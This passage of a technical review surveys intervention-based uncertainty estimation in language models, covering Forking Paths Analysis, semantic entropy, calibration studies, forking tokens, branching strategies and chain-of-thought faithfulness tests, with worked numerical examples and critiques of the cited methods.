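# Intervention-based uncertainty in language models: perturbing a prefix or internal state and comparing the continuations

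## What is compared, and what counts as uncertainty

To estimate how settled a language model's output is, intervention-based methods change the text the model is continuing, or the model's internal state, and measure how far the new output departs from the original. The more common methods leave both unchanged and instead read a probability off the model, ask it how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

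*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A model asked "Who is the current British head of state?" may begin its answer with "The current year is", followed by either 2021 or 2024. It then names Queen Elizabeth after 2021 and King Charles after 2024. Because the year has already determined the answer, the model gives the name a probability close to 100%. Anyone who looked only at the name would conclude that the model was sure, and would miss the earlier uncertainty about which year it would write.

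### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, which is added to the prefix, and the step repeats. A continuation is the text the model generates after a given prefix.

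Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prefix should give the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. Sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding when the temperature is close to zero, and picks unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the prefix for everything after it, which is how a wrong year leads to a wrong monarch. The model also computes hidden states, which are vectors of activations at each token and layer, and uses them to produce the next-token probabilities. A researcher with access to the model's internals can change these states as well as the text.

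### The four parts of the method

An experiment of this kind needs a baseline, an intervention, a comparison point and a divergence.

The baseline is usually a base path, which is a single unperturbed generation, such as the one in which the model wrote 2024. The intervention is a deliberate change to the prefix or to a hidden state while everything else stays fixed. In this example, the researcher replaces 2024 with 2021 and keeps the same question, model and temperature. The comparison point is the later place in the text where the researcher compares the two versions, which here is the final answer. The researcher samples many continuations from each version of the prefix, and the share that ends in each possible answer is that version's outcome distribution. The divergence measures how far apart the two outcome distributions are.

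All four are choices that affect the result. If only the next token were compared, swapping the year might show no effect, since a full stop can follow either year. The intervention also needs restraint. Replacing the year with "coconut" would probably make the continuation strange, but this would reveal little about what the model was likely to write. Bigelow and colleagues use the same word to make this point, and they use only replacement tokens to which the model already gave a reasonable probability.

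### Estimates that perturb nothing

Token probability is the uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One weakness, shown by the head-of-state example, is that the tokens of the final answer may look certain only because of something earlier in the text. In general, uncertainty seems to be spread very unevenly across a text. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of nine Qwen and Llama models, reports that next-token uncertainty is near zero at most steps and spikes at a few. In 16% to 47% of the wrong outputs, depending on the model, the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 at the step where the model committed to an answer.

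One can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. But even without any perturbation, stated confidence can differ greatly from token-probability confidence. On a ten-choice exam where small models got 16% to 29% right, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

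The remaining option is to sample several answers and measure their spread. The standard measure is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ for outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) showed that applying entropy directly to text counts different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Treated as three different strings, these answers have an entropy of 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33.

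To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if a second, usually smaller model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the raw text. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a new random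 seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes name the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. If the model has learned a false fact and repeats it every time, the entropy is low and the method misses the error. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail, as when the method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers. In an accompanying blog post with the same title (2024), the Oxford group OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering the question.

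Semantic entropy did less well in a later comparison. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On trivia questions with Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.847 for the plain probability of the answer, 0.753 for semantic entropy and 0.731 for stated confidence. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, semantic entropy was slightly ahead of answer probability, 0.699 to 0.676. On school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy scored 0.511, close to chance. The two best methods overall also measured agreement between samples, so the results still support measuring spread, but which estimate does best depends on the task and the model.

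Ou and colleagues distinguish four sources of variation: the input, the model's parameters, the next-token probabilities and the decoding. Repeated sampling, such as drawing ten answers to one question, keeps the input and the parameters fixed and varies only the random draws. If the answers split 60/40 between King Charles and Queen Elizabeth, semantic entropy will reflect the split, but it takes an intervention to show that the split depends entirely on the year.

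### Being sure, being right, and not knowing

None of these numbers is automatically a probability of being correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Bigelow and colleagues explicitly measure something else, the model's degree of belief, which they read from the outcome distribution whether or not the belief is true. If 90% of the continuations from a prefix end in King Charles, that is how often the model reaches that answer from that prefix, and it could reach a wrong answer just as often.

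Calibration is also different from ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Over the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, a rate of 0.103. The forecasts were very poorly calibrated, but they could still have helped someone choose which problems to try first. A solved problem had received a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, compared with five of the other 70.

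Not all models are that overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave about 98% confidence on the answers it was surest of and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 somewhat older models on four-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Five of the 15 did worse than guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Its main finding, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, has weaker support because the top two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places.

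A spread of answers can reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the question, or both. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further training or context will improve on a forecast of 50%. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model that has learned the answer may still produce several valid responses because the question is ambiguous.

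The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unsettled, partly because epistemic uncertainty has conflicting definitions. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two: either the outcome is always yes, or it is always no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means how many models remain. Both definitions are in use. The paper also cites experiments on image classifiers in which separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates measured nearly the same thing.

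An intervention avoids some of this dispute because the researcher must choose something specific to change. If adding today's date to the prompt removes the split between Charles and Elizabeth, the missing date caused the split. That result is the same whether the uncertainty is called epistemic (the model lacked the date) or aleatoric (the question left it out). Kirchhof and colleagues make the related point that an underspecified question to a chatbot looks irreducibly uncertain only until the system can ask what the user meant.

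### Intervention-conditioned divergence

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how uncertainty signals move through a model and the systems around it. It defines an uncertainty signal as any quantity that someone downstream treats as evidence of uncertainty. Its taxonomy includes the approach under the name *intervention-conditioned divergence*. This method compares, at some later position, a baseline run with one or more deliberately perturbed variants of the same request, and treats the divergence between them as the uncertainty signal.

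Xia and colleagues divide intervention-based uncertainty into two forms. Continuation sensitivity is how much the outcomes change when someone alters a prefix or an internal state, as in the year example. Source attribution assigns parts of the uncertainty to particular inputs or components by perturbing each while holding the others fixed. If a model answers from a question and a retrieved document, one can vary the document alone, then the question alone, and then both together to see whether they interact. The procedure is similar in the two cases, but the meaning of the resulting number depends on what one perturbed. Xia and colleagues write that both forms recur across the literature, but they cite only one work for each: a study of hidden states by Amir Zur and colleagues, and one by Yucheng Tang and colleagues on a model that reads heart scans together with text. The split is a sensible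 way to organise the subject, but it doesn't yet summarise a large body of results.

Xia and colleagues class the method as diagnostic. In their scheme, a signal has a diagnostic role when people use it to inspect, rank or warn, and a control role when it directly determines what happens next, such as whether the model stops, retries or takes a different branch. Intervention-conditioned divergence counts as diagnostic because it is mainly used to find where and how outputs differ. If a system used the same divergence to steer generation, it would become a control signal and have to meet a different standard of evidence. Diagnosis mostly needs a useful ordering, whereas control needs a threshold that holds steady from case to case. The conjecture forecasts above would provide a useful ordering but could easily lack a steady threshold.

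Intervention-based methods are harder to distinguish from methods that merely pool many samples. Semantic entropy also compares several runs of one request, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a check of consistency across random seeds. Under this definition, a new seed is not an intervention, because it doesn't target a particular token, input or state, and the aim is a single score for the whole batch. Xia and colleagues put such work in a separate category, the consolidation of multiple samples. When a study makes deliberate perturbations and then combines the results into one score, they classify it by its main contribution, so two papers with nearly the same procedure could fall into different categories.

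A stronger reason to keep the two apart is that pooling continuations from different prefixes hides whether the prefix affects them. Suppose one model produces 100 continuations after "2021" that all end in Queen Elizabeth, and 100 after "2024" that all end in King Charles. Another model ignores the year and splits evenly between the two names after either prefix. Both pools are evenly split, although the year determines the name only in the first model. Distinguishing the models requires knowing which prefix produced each continuation.

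### Two scores or two distributions

The definition leaves open what should be compared. Xia and colleagues' notation defines the divergence as being between two uncertainty *signals*, one from the baseline and one from the perturbed variant, and their examples of signals include token probabilities and entropy. But when they describe the research, they refer to divergence in later outcome *distributions*. The two descriptions don't necessarily contradict each other, since they allow a signal to be richer than a single number, and a whole distribution could count as one. Still, a reader could follow the definition faithfully in two ways and get opposite results.

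Comparing the distributions of answers before and after an intervention can reveal a change that comparing uncertainty scores misses. For example, 90% of continuations might end in answer A and 10% in answer B before the intervention, with the percentages reversed afterwards. The entropy would still be 0.33 nats and the probability of the leading answer would still be 0.9, even though 0.8 of the probability had moved from A to B and the model's preferred answer had changed.

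Entropy can also change a lot when the distribution moves relatively little. If the intervention changes the probabilities from 0.9/0.1 to 0.6/0.4, entropy doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, although only 0.3 of the probability has moved and A is still more likely. This effect is larger than the one in the previous example when measured by change in entropy, but much smaller when measured by distance between distributions.

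*A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far entropy falls when a question comes with a supporting passage, and it faces a version of this problem because a change near zero is ambiguous. The answers may have been stable with and without the passage, or they may have varied in both conditions, perhaps because the model failed to use the passage. For example, one model was told that Normandy had been exporting "fighting horsemen" but still varied between armor, horses and knights when asked about Norman exports. The method therefore adds a second check, which pools the answers from both conditions and measures whether they agree. This would catch the flip from A to B, since the pooled answers split evenly, but it would not distinguish a flip from two sets of answers that were each split evenly between A and B.

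Comparing outcome distributions is the right way to find the places where a generation could have gone differently. A score computed from the distributions can change only if they do, but they can also change while the score stays the same. Scores do have the advantage of showing the direction of a change. A distance between distributions is the same whether an intervention moved the answer probabilities from 0.9/0.1 to 0.6/0.4 or back again, so someone who wants to know whether a document made a model *more* certain also needs the change in entropy.

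## Changing one token and sampling the rest again

In the head-of-state example, a reader can guess that the year matters. Forking Paths Analysis, a method developed by Bigelow and colleagues, looks for such tokens without relying on a guess. At each position in a response, it swaps in other tokens that the model could plausibly have written there, lets the model finish each version, and records the answers. Bigelow and colleagues use it to test their Forking Tokens Hypothesis, the hypothesis that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can greatly change the outcome of the text that follows. A forking token is one whose replacement has this effect.

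Replacing one token with a plausible alternative shouldn't usually change the outcome. A model that could write either "so" or "therefore" ought to reach the same answer after both. Some forks are unsurprising, since a story in which Billy wakes up in a hotel will differ from one in which he wakes up in a spaceship. It would be odd, though, if a model wrote about a summer holiday after "Billy woke up in a" and science fiction after "Billy woke up in the". Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks of this kind would be a sign that the model hadn't planned its ending and was choosing it token by token.

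### From one response to thousands

The procedure starts with a base path, which the model generates by greedy decoding. At every position, the researcher records the probabilities of the most likely tokens and keeps up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. For each token kept, the researcher takes the base path up to that position, adds the token, and samples 30 continuations from the model. A second language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash in the original experiments) then extracts the final answer from each continuation. Short scripts standardize the answers so that, for example, "1" and "1.0" count as the same.

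This gives two kinds of outcome distribution. The distribution $o_{t,w}$ describes what happens after one particular token $w$ at position $t$. The distribution $o_t$ describes the position as a whole, before the model has chosen a token there. It averages over the possible tokens, each weighted by its probability given the prefix $x_{<t}$:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Suppose that, after "The current year is", the model gives 2024 a probability of 0.6, 2021 a probability of 0.3 and 2023 a probability of 0.1. Every continuation after 2024 ends in King Charles, and every continuation after 2021 ends in Queen Elizabeth. Of the 30 continuations after 2023, 27 end in Charles and 3 in Elizabeth. Then $o_t$ gives Charles 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69 and Elizabeth 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31. One position later, the base path already contains 2024, so Charles has a probability of 1.

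The formula in the paper also weights each continuation by its own probability. This is correct when summing over every possible continuation, but likely continuations already appear more often in a sample of 30. Weighting them would count the probability twice and favour short continuations, which have fewer token probabilities to multiply. The unweighted share of the 30 continuations, used in the example above, is the safer estimate.

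The method works without access to the model's weights, as long as you can see its next-token probabilities and have it continue a partial answer. Two versions with the same prefix have the same hidden states up to the swapped token, so any unwritten plan encoded in those states is also the same. Apart from sampling noise, any difference in the answers therefore comes from the token.

### Sudden changes along the base path

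Plotting $o_t$ from the first token to the last shows how the likely answers change as the response grows. If a forking token lies on the path, the plot should show stable stretches with an abrupt break between them. Bigelow and colleagues look for these breaks with Bayesian change-point detection, which divides a time series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at each position. This separates a slow drift, which appears as a slope within a segment, from a fork, which appears as a jump between two segments.

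The software they use handles one number per position, so they replace each $o_t$ with its L2 distance from the starting distribution $o_0$ (the square root of the summed squared differences between the probabilities). They then divide the probability that the series has at least one change point by the probability that it has none. If the ratio is above 9, meaning the probability of at least one change is above 90%, they count the response as having a change point. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but strictly it is the posterior odds, because it takes into account how likely each hypothesis was beforehand.

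Reducing the distribution to its distance from the start can hide a change. If a model begins with three equally likely answers, becomes certain of the first, and then becomes certain of the second instead, the distance is 0.82 both before and after the switch. The test also relied on some judgement by eye. Bigelow and colleagues tuned the software's noise setting by hand because it reported tiny fluctuations as change points when a series hardly moved. They chose L2 over two other distances because it agreed best with the changes visible in the plots.

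They asked whether forking tokens might just be unlikely tokens that threw the model off course, but found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. Many of the clearest change points fell on very likely tokens. This is puzzling because writing a likely token can't change the outcome distribution much. If the base-path token had a probability of 0.95, 95% of $o_t$ already consisted of what happens after that token, so writing it can move at most 5% of the outcome probability. A large jump at a single position is possible only where the model could easily have written something else. Some of the change points on near-certain tokens are therefore probably small shifts, sampling noise, or real jumps that the software placed a token or so away from where they happened.

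### The chance of leaving the path

Change-point detection can also miss forks where the alternative token wasn't sampled. Suppose the base-path token has a probability of 0.9, and the only alternative, at 0.1, would reverse the answer. Choosing the likely token shifts the outcome probabilities by only 0.1, which may be too small to detect, even though sampling from that point would reverse the answer one time in ten.

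Bigelow and colleagues count such cases using survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study the time until events such as deaths or machine failures. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the probability that the event happens at a given step if it hasn't happened already. Here, the event is drawing a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. An alternative $w$ qualifies if the L2 distance between its outcome distribution and that of the base-path token is greater than 0.6. With two possible answers, that means moving more than 0.42 of the probability from one to the other, for example from 90/10 to 45/55. The hazard $h(t)$ is the total probability of all the qualifying tokens at position $t$.

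The survival rate $S(t)$ should then be the probability of getting as far as position $t$ without drawing any of them. The paper prints this formula:

$$S(t) = 1 - \prod_{t'=1}^{t} h(t')$$

The usual formula for discrete steps, which appears for instance in a review by Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues (2023), *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis*, is different:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(t')\bigr)$$

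With a hazard of 2% at every token, the printed formula gives a survival rate of 0.98 after one token, 0.9996 after two, and practically 1 after 100. That is wrong, because the chance of having survived so far can't rise with more tokens. The printed formula gives the probability that at least one position did not draw a forking token. The usual formula gives 0.98 after one token, 0.96 after two, and $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$ after 100.

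The mistake seems to be only in the write-up. The paper describes survival curves that fall along the response and reports average final rates between 0.13 and 0.33. The printed formula gives 0.13 only if the hazard is at least 0.87 at every token, so the calculations almost certainly used the usual formula.

The 2% example also shows how small risks add up. Because the method ignores alternatives below 5%, the hazard at any one position is either zero or at least 0.05, but a few risky positions are enough to make the survival rate low. If twenty positions have a hazard of 10% and the rest have none, the survival rate is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. Longer responses also tend to have lower final rates because they contain more positions, which makes it hard to compare tasks whose responses differ in length.

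### What GPT-3.5 did

The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Bigelow and colleagues released them in December 2024 and presented them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used a text-completion version of GPT-3.5. On six of the seven tasks, the prompt told the model to think step by step, and it reasoned briefly before answering. Newer models reason at much greater length. Each base path required sampling about a million tokens and cost about $2, so the researchers used only 30 questions from each task.

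| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change point | Mean final survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | School maths problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
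| HotpotQA | Questions that need several linked facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story leading to one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The difference between LastLetter and CoinFlip is too large to be due to the random choice of questions, but the differences among AQuA, GSM8k, MMLU and HotpotQA could well be. With 30 questions, an observed share of 30% is compatible with a true share from about 17% to 48%.

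The position of the change points matters as much as their number. In LastLetter, many come at the very end, when the model writes out its answer after being uncertain throughout. A collapse in uncertainty is much less surprising there than in the middle of the reasoning, because the model has to commit to an answer at some point. AQuA and MMLU also have many late change points, though most of those in AQuA, HotpotQA and GSM8k occur around the middle, where they may correspond to individual reasoning steps. StoryCloze more often shows a gradual drift from one ending to the other that can't be traced to a particular token.

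Some forks occur at tokens that seem unimportant. In one GSM8k problem about electricity use, the leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The parenthesis only introduced a detail that the answer didn't need. Another fork occurred at a space in place of a colon. These cases support the more surprising form of the hypothesis, but they are selected examples, and 30 continuations per token is a small sample. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) later showed that much of the apparent volatility between tokens is sampling noise, but that sharp forks remain with many more samples.

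The survival rates are harder to accept. In CoinFlip, GPT-3.5's outcome distribution seemed to be concentrated on one answer from the first token, and it mostly changed little after that. Yet a mean survival rate of 0.20 implies an 80% chance of sampling, at some point in the response, a token that moves at least 0.42 of the probability to another answer. If so, about a third of the responses sampled from the beginning ($0.8 \times 0.42 \approx 0.34$) should have ended in another answer, and the distribution would not have looked so concentrated at the start.

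Part of the problem may be that the survival formula uses the base path's hazards throughout, although later hazards might differ once the model draws a harmless alternative and leaves that path. Across all the tasks, the number of change points in a response did not correlate with its survival rate. Bigelow and colleagues take this to mean that the two tests find different forking tokens, which is plausible because the change-point test looks for shifts along the base path, while the survival test considers alternative tokens that lead away from it. But the CoinFlip figures suggest that the survival test's claim that a sampled response will usually undergo a major shift needs more support than the claim that sharp changes exist.

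### Forty per cent at the start, a hundred at the end

The clearest case in the paper is a HotpotQA question that requires the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led the outcome distribution for about the first 30 tokens. In its first reasoning step, the response named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. At the token "Mia", the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara and stayed there. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the continuations led to a completely different set of answers. The response later placed Sara in a film she wasn't in, but the answer no longer depended on that error.

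Bigelow and colleagues compared this with three standard confidence estimates. They sampled 300 complete responses from the beginning, appended "Therefore, the answer is" to the base path and read off the token probability, and asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. Robin Tunney was the most common answer in the 300 responses, which were sampled from the first token, at about 40%. The other two estimates, measured at the last token, were close to 100% for Mia Sara.

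These numbers are consistent because they are estimated from different prefixes. The estimate at the first token averages over all the responses the model might write, while the estimate at the last token covers only responses that begin with the text already written, including the claim about Mia Sara. If four of ten sampled responses end in Robin Tunney, three in Mia Sara and three in other names, the estimated probability of Tunney at the start is 40%, even if the model gives each response's answer a probability of 100% by the time it reaches it.

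Greedy decoding ended in an answer that wasn't the most probable one because it picks the most probable token at each step, without comparing whole answers. Suppose that "Mia" had a probability of 0.35 at the fork, "Robin" had 0.3, and various other openings shared the remaining 0.35, with most of them eventually leading to Robin Tunney. "Mia" would be the most probable next token even though most continuations ended in Tunney. These probabilities are invented, but the same thing happened in the electricity problem. Most responses sampled from the start reached the correct answer, 21, while the base path ended in 3,528 with almost complete certainty.

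In a physics question from MMLU, by contrast, next-token probabilities would have pointed to the fork without any resampling. The response had written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and greedy decoding produced 9.8. If next-token probabilities were generally enough to find forks, most of the million tokens per response would be unnecessary.

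### Uncertain tokens that change nothing

A popular shortcut uses next-token probabilities alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. They call the tokens in this top fifth "forking tokens" because many are words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which can begin a new line of reasoning.

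This usage differs from that of Bigelow and colleagues, for whom a fork depends on whether the possible next tokens lead to different outcomes. Entropy measures only how uncertain the model is about the next token. If a model is evenly split between "company" and "company's", the entropy is 0.693, just enough for the token to count as a forking token for Wang and colleagues, even if every continuation ends in the same answer. If the model gives one token 95% and another 5%, the entropy is only 0.20, but the 5% token may reverse the answer every time the model draws it. Entropy sets an upper limit on how much a choice of token can matter on average, since a choice that the model has nearly settled can't often have a large effect, but it sets no lower limit.

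Wang and colleagues have good evidence that high-entropy tokens are useful for controlling sampling and for training. When they varied the sampling temperature separately for high-entropy and other tokens, lowering it hurt performance more at the high-entropy tokens. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, using updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher on the 2025 exam. They did not replace individual tokens in either experiment to see whether the answer changed.

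Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, did make that check. Their task was to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, such as the number of treasury shares at the end of a given year. They took the five highest-entropy positions in a greedy response. At each position, they substituted the three most probable alternative tokens one at a time and had the model write ten continuations after each. They classed the position as a forking token if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations reached a different final answer from the original response.

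The "company" and "company's" pair comes from their case study of a position that has high entropy but doesn't affect the answer. Real decision points in an example response included the choice between "2024" and "2023", which sets the date of one of the numbers, and between "different" and "consistent", which gives the verdict. Once synonyms were removed, the forking tokens also differed with training. A model trained on human-written reasoning before reinforcement learning forked at words tied to the task, such as "different" and "annual", while a model trained with reinforcement learning alone forked more at "but", "if" and "because".

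The method of Pang and colleagues removes false alarms among the high-entropy tokens, but it tests only those tokens, so it misses forks at positions with lower entropy. It can also raise new false alarms, because it compares the new continuations with the one original response instead of with fresh continuations from the unchanged prefix. If the unchanged prefix would lead to a different answer from the original response's six times out of ten, swapping in a synonym would do so about as often, and the method would flag the synonym as a fork. The method also sets no minimum probability for the alternatives, so at some positions the third choice may be a token that the model would hardly ever write.

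*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also suggests that many uncertain tokens are unimportant, though it judges importance by whether a token helps plan the reasoning. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the rest seemed to vary only the phrasing. This fits the idea of using entropy to narrow the search for important tokens, but knowing that a token helps plan the reasoning doesn't establish how replacing it would change the continuation.

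*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) replaced the first token of the response. On GSM8k problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most likely about 0.00001. The share of correct answers was nearly the same whichever of the top 20 tokens came first. The average could hide first tokens that help on some problems and hurt on others, and two equally accurate sets of answers can contain different mistakes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the first token usually determines whether this model gets a school maths problem right.

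### Branching on purpose

If some positions matter more than others, spending more computation on them could improve answers. A common way to improve accuracy, called parallel thinking, is to sample many complete responses and take a majority vote. These responses all branch at the first token. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) tests branching later. Its method, Fork-Think, has the model write up to 2,048 tokens greedily, then picks one position in this seed path, samples 32 continuations from there, and takes the majority answer.

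The experiments covered three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than parallel thinking with 32 responses in all nine combinations of model and test. Accuracy was roughly unchanged overall, rising in five combinations, staying the same in one and falling in three. The largest gain was 4.0 points, for Phi-4 on AIME 2025, and the largest loss was 4.8 points, for a DeepSeek model on GPQA-Diamond. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and most of the AIME differences, averaged over five runs, are smaller than that.

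Some of the saving comes from the model writing the shared beginning once instead of 32 times. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, this explains less than a third of the saving. Sharing 2,048 tokens among 32 branches on 30 problems saves at most 1.9 million tokens, but the total fell by 6.0 million, from 20.2 to 14.2 million. The continuations must also have been shorter. The reason is unclear, but the seed path had a slightly different prompt from the full responses in the comparison, which may have contributed.

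Al-Khalili and colleagues divided the seed path into five equal parts and compared accuracy by which part contained the fork. Forks in the middle or later parts often did better than branching from the start, while very early forks often did worse. On AIME 2024, the best results for Qwen3-8B came from the third and fifth parts, and for the DeepSeek model from the third and fourth. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each problem has only one fork. The five parts therefore contain different problems, about six each on average, and a part may look good because its problems were easy. A better test would fork the same problem in several places.

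They also report that 83% of the forks on AIME 2024 fell within or just after a key reasoning step, such as the middle of an equation. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how much of the whole seed path fits the same description, which could be most of it in a solution to a competition maths problem.

A more basic problem with treating these positions as forks is that the formula used to choose them selects the position where the model is *most* sure of the next token. Al-Khalili and colleagues say that they branch where the model is least confident, and they define confidence as the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens. Their formula picks the position with the lowest average, but the average is highest when the ten tokens are equally likely. Ten tokens at 0.1 each have an average log-probability of −2.3, while one token at 0.991 and nine at 0.001 each have an average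 of −6.2.

The tokens they found suggest that the code did the same. The most common ones were digits, variables and operators such as "=" and "+", and Wang and colleagues list parts of mathematical expressions among the tokens with the *lowest* entropy. At such a position, nearly all 32 branches would begin with the same token and separate only later. Fork-Think would then test sharing the first part of a response, and would provide little evidence about the token at which the branches start.

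Another experiment chose the position with the highest entropy. On the two AIME exams, this gave higher accuracy than the original rule in one of six cases, equal accuracy in one and lower accuracy in four, and every difference was smaller than one exam problem. It used more tokens in all six. Branching at the most uncertain token therefore showed no sign of improving answers here, as one would expect if many uncertain tokens affect only the wording.

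Branching late also means that every continuation inherits any mistakes in the shared prefix, a problem that branching at the start avoids. Had the model branched just after writing "Mia Sara", nearly all 32 continuations would have named the wrong actress, and the majority vote would have looked decisive. Branching just before the name would have allowed continuations to name Robin Tunney instead. Errors of this kind could explain the DeepSeek model's loss on GPQA-Diamond, although the experiments don't show whether they do.

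## Replacing or correcting a whole step

Replacing one token often leaves the meaning of a sentence unchanged. To test whether a reasoning step matters, researchers therefore replace or remove a whole sentence, or change an intermediate answer, and let the model continue. These changes are easier to interpret than a swapped token, but the model has more ways to undo them. It can return to the removed idea a few sentences later or correct an inserted mistake.

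Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed two early tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one, they cut a chain of thought short and had the model answer immediately. In the other, they added a mistake to one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the missing or altered text.

### Answering too early

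In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the first test to measure what they call the forced-answer importance of every sentence in a response. After each sentence, they interrupt the model, append "Therefore, the final answer is", and sample 100 answers. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it, which is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

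This measure can miss the effect of a sentence that sets up a calculation. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning at first pointed to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, the model wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually led to 19. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue freely, this sentence sharply raised the share of correct answers. Forcing an immediate answer hid the effect because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

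### Resampling a sentence

Their main measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish. For a sentence $S_i$, the researcher samples 100 continuations from the prefix that includes it and 100 from the prefix that ends just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$. The researcher keeps only the continuations in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, and compares the final answers $A$:

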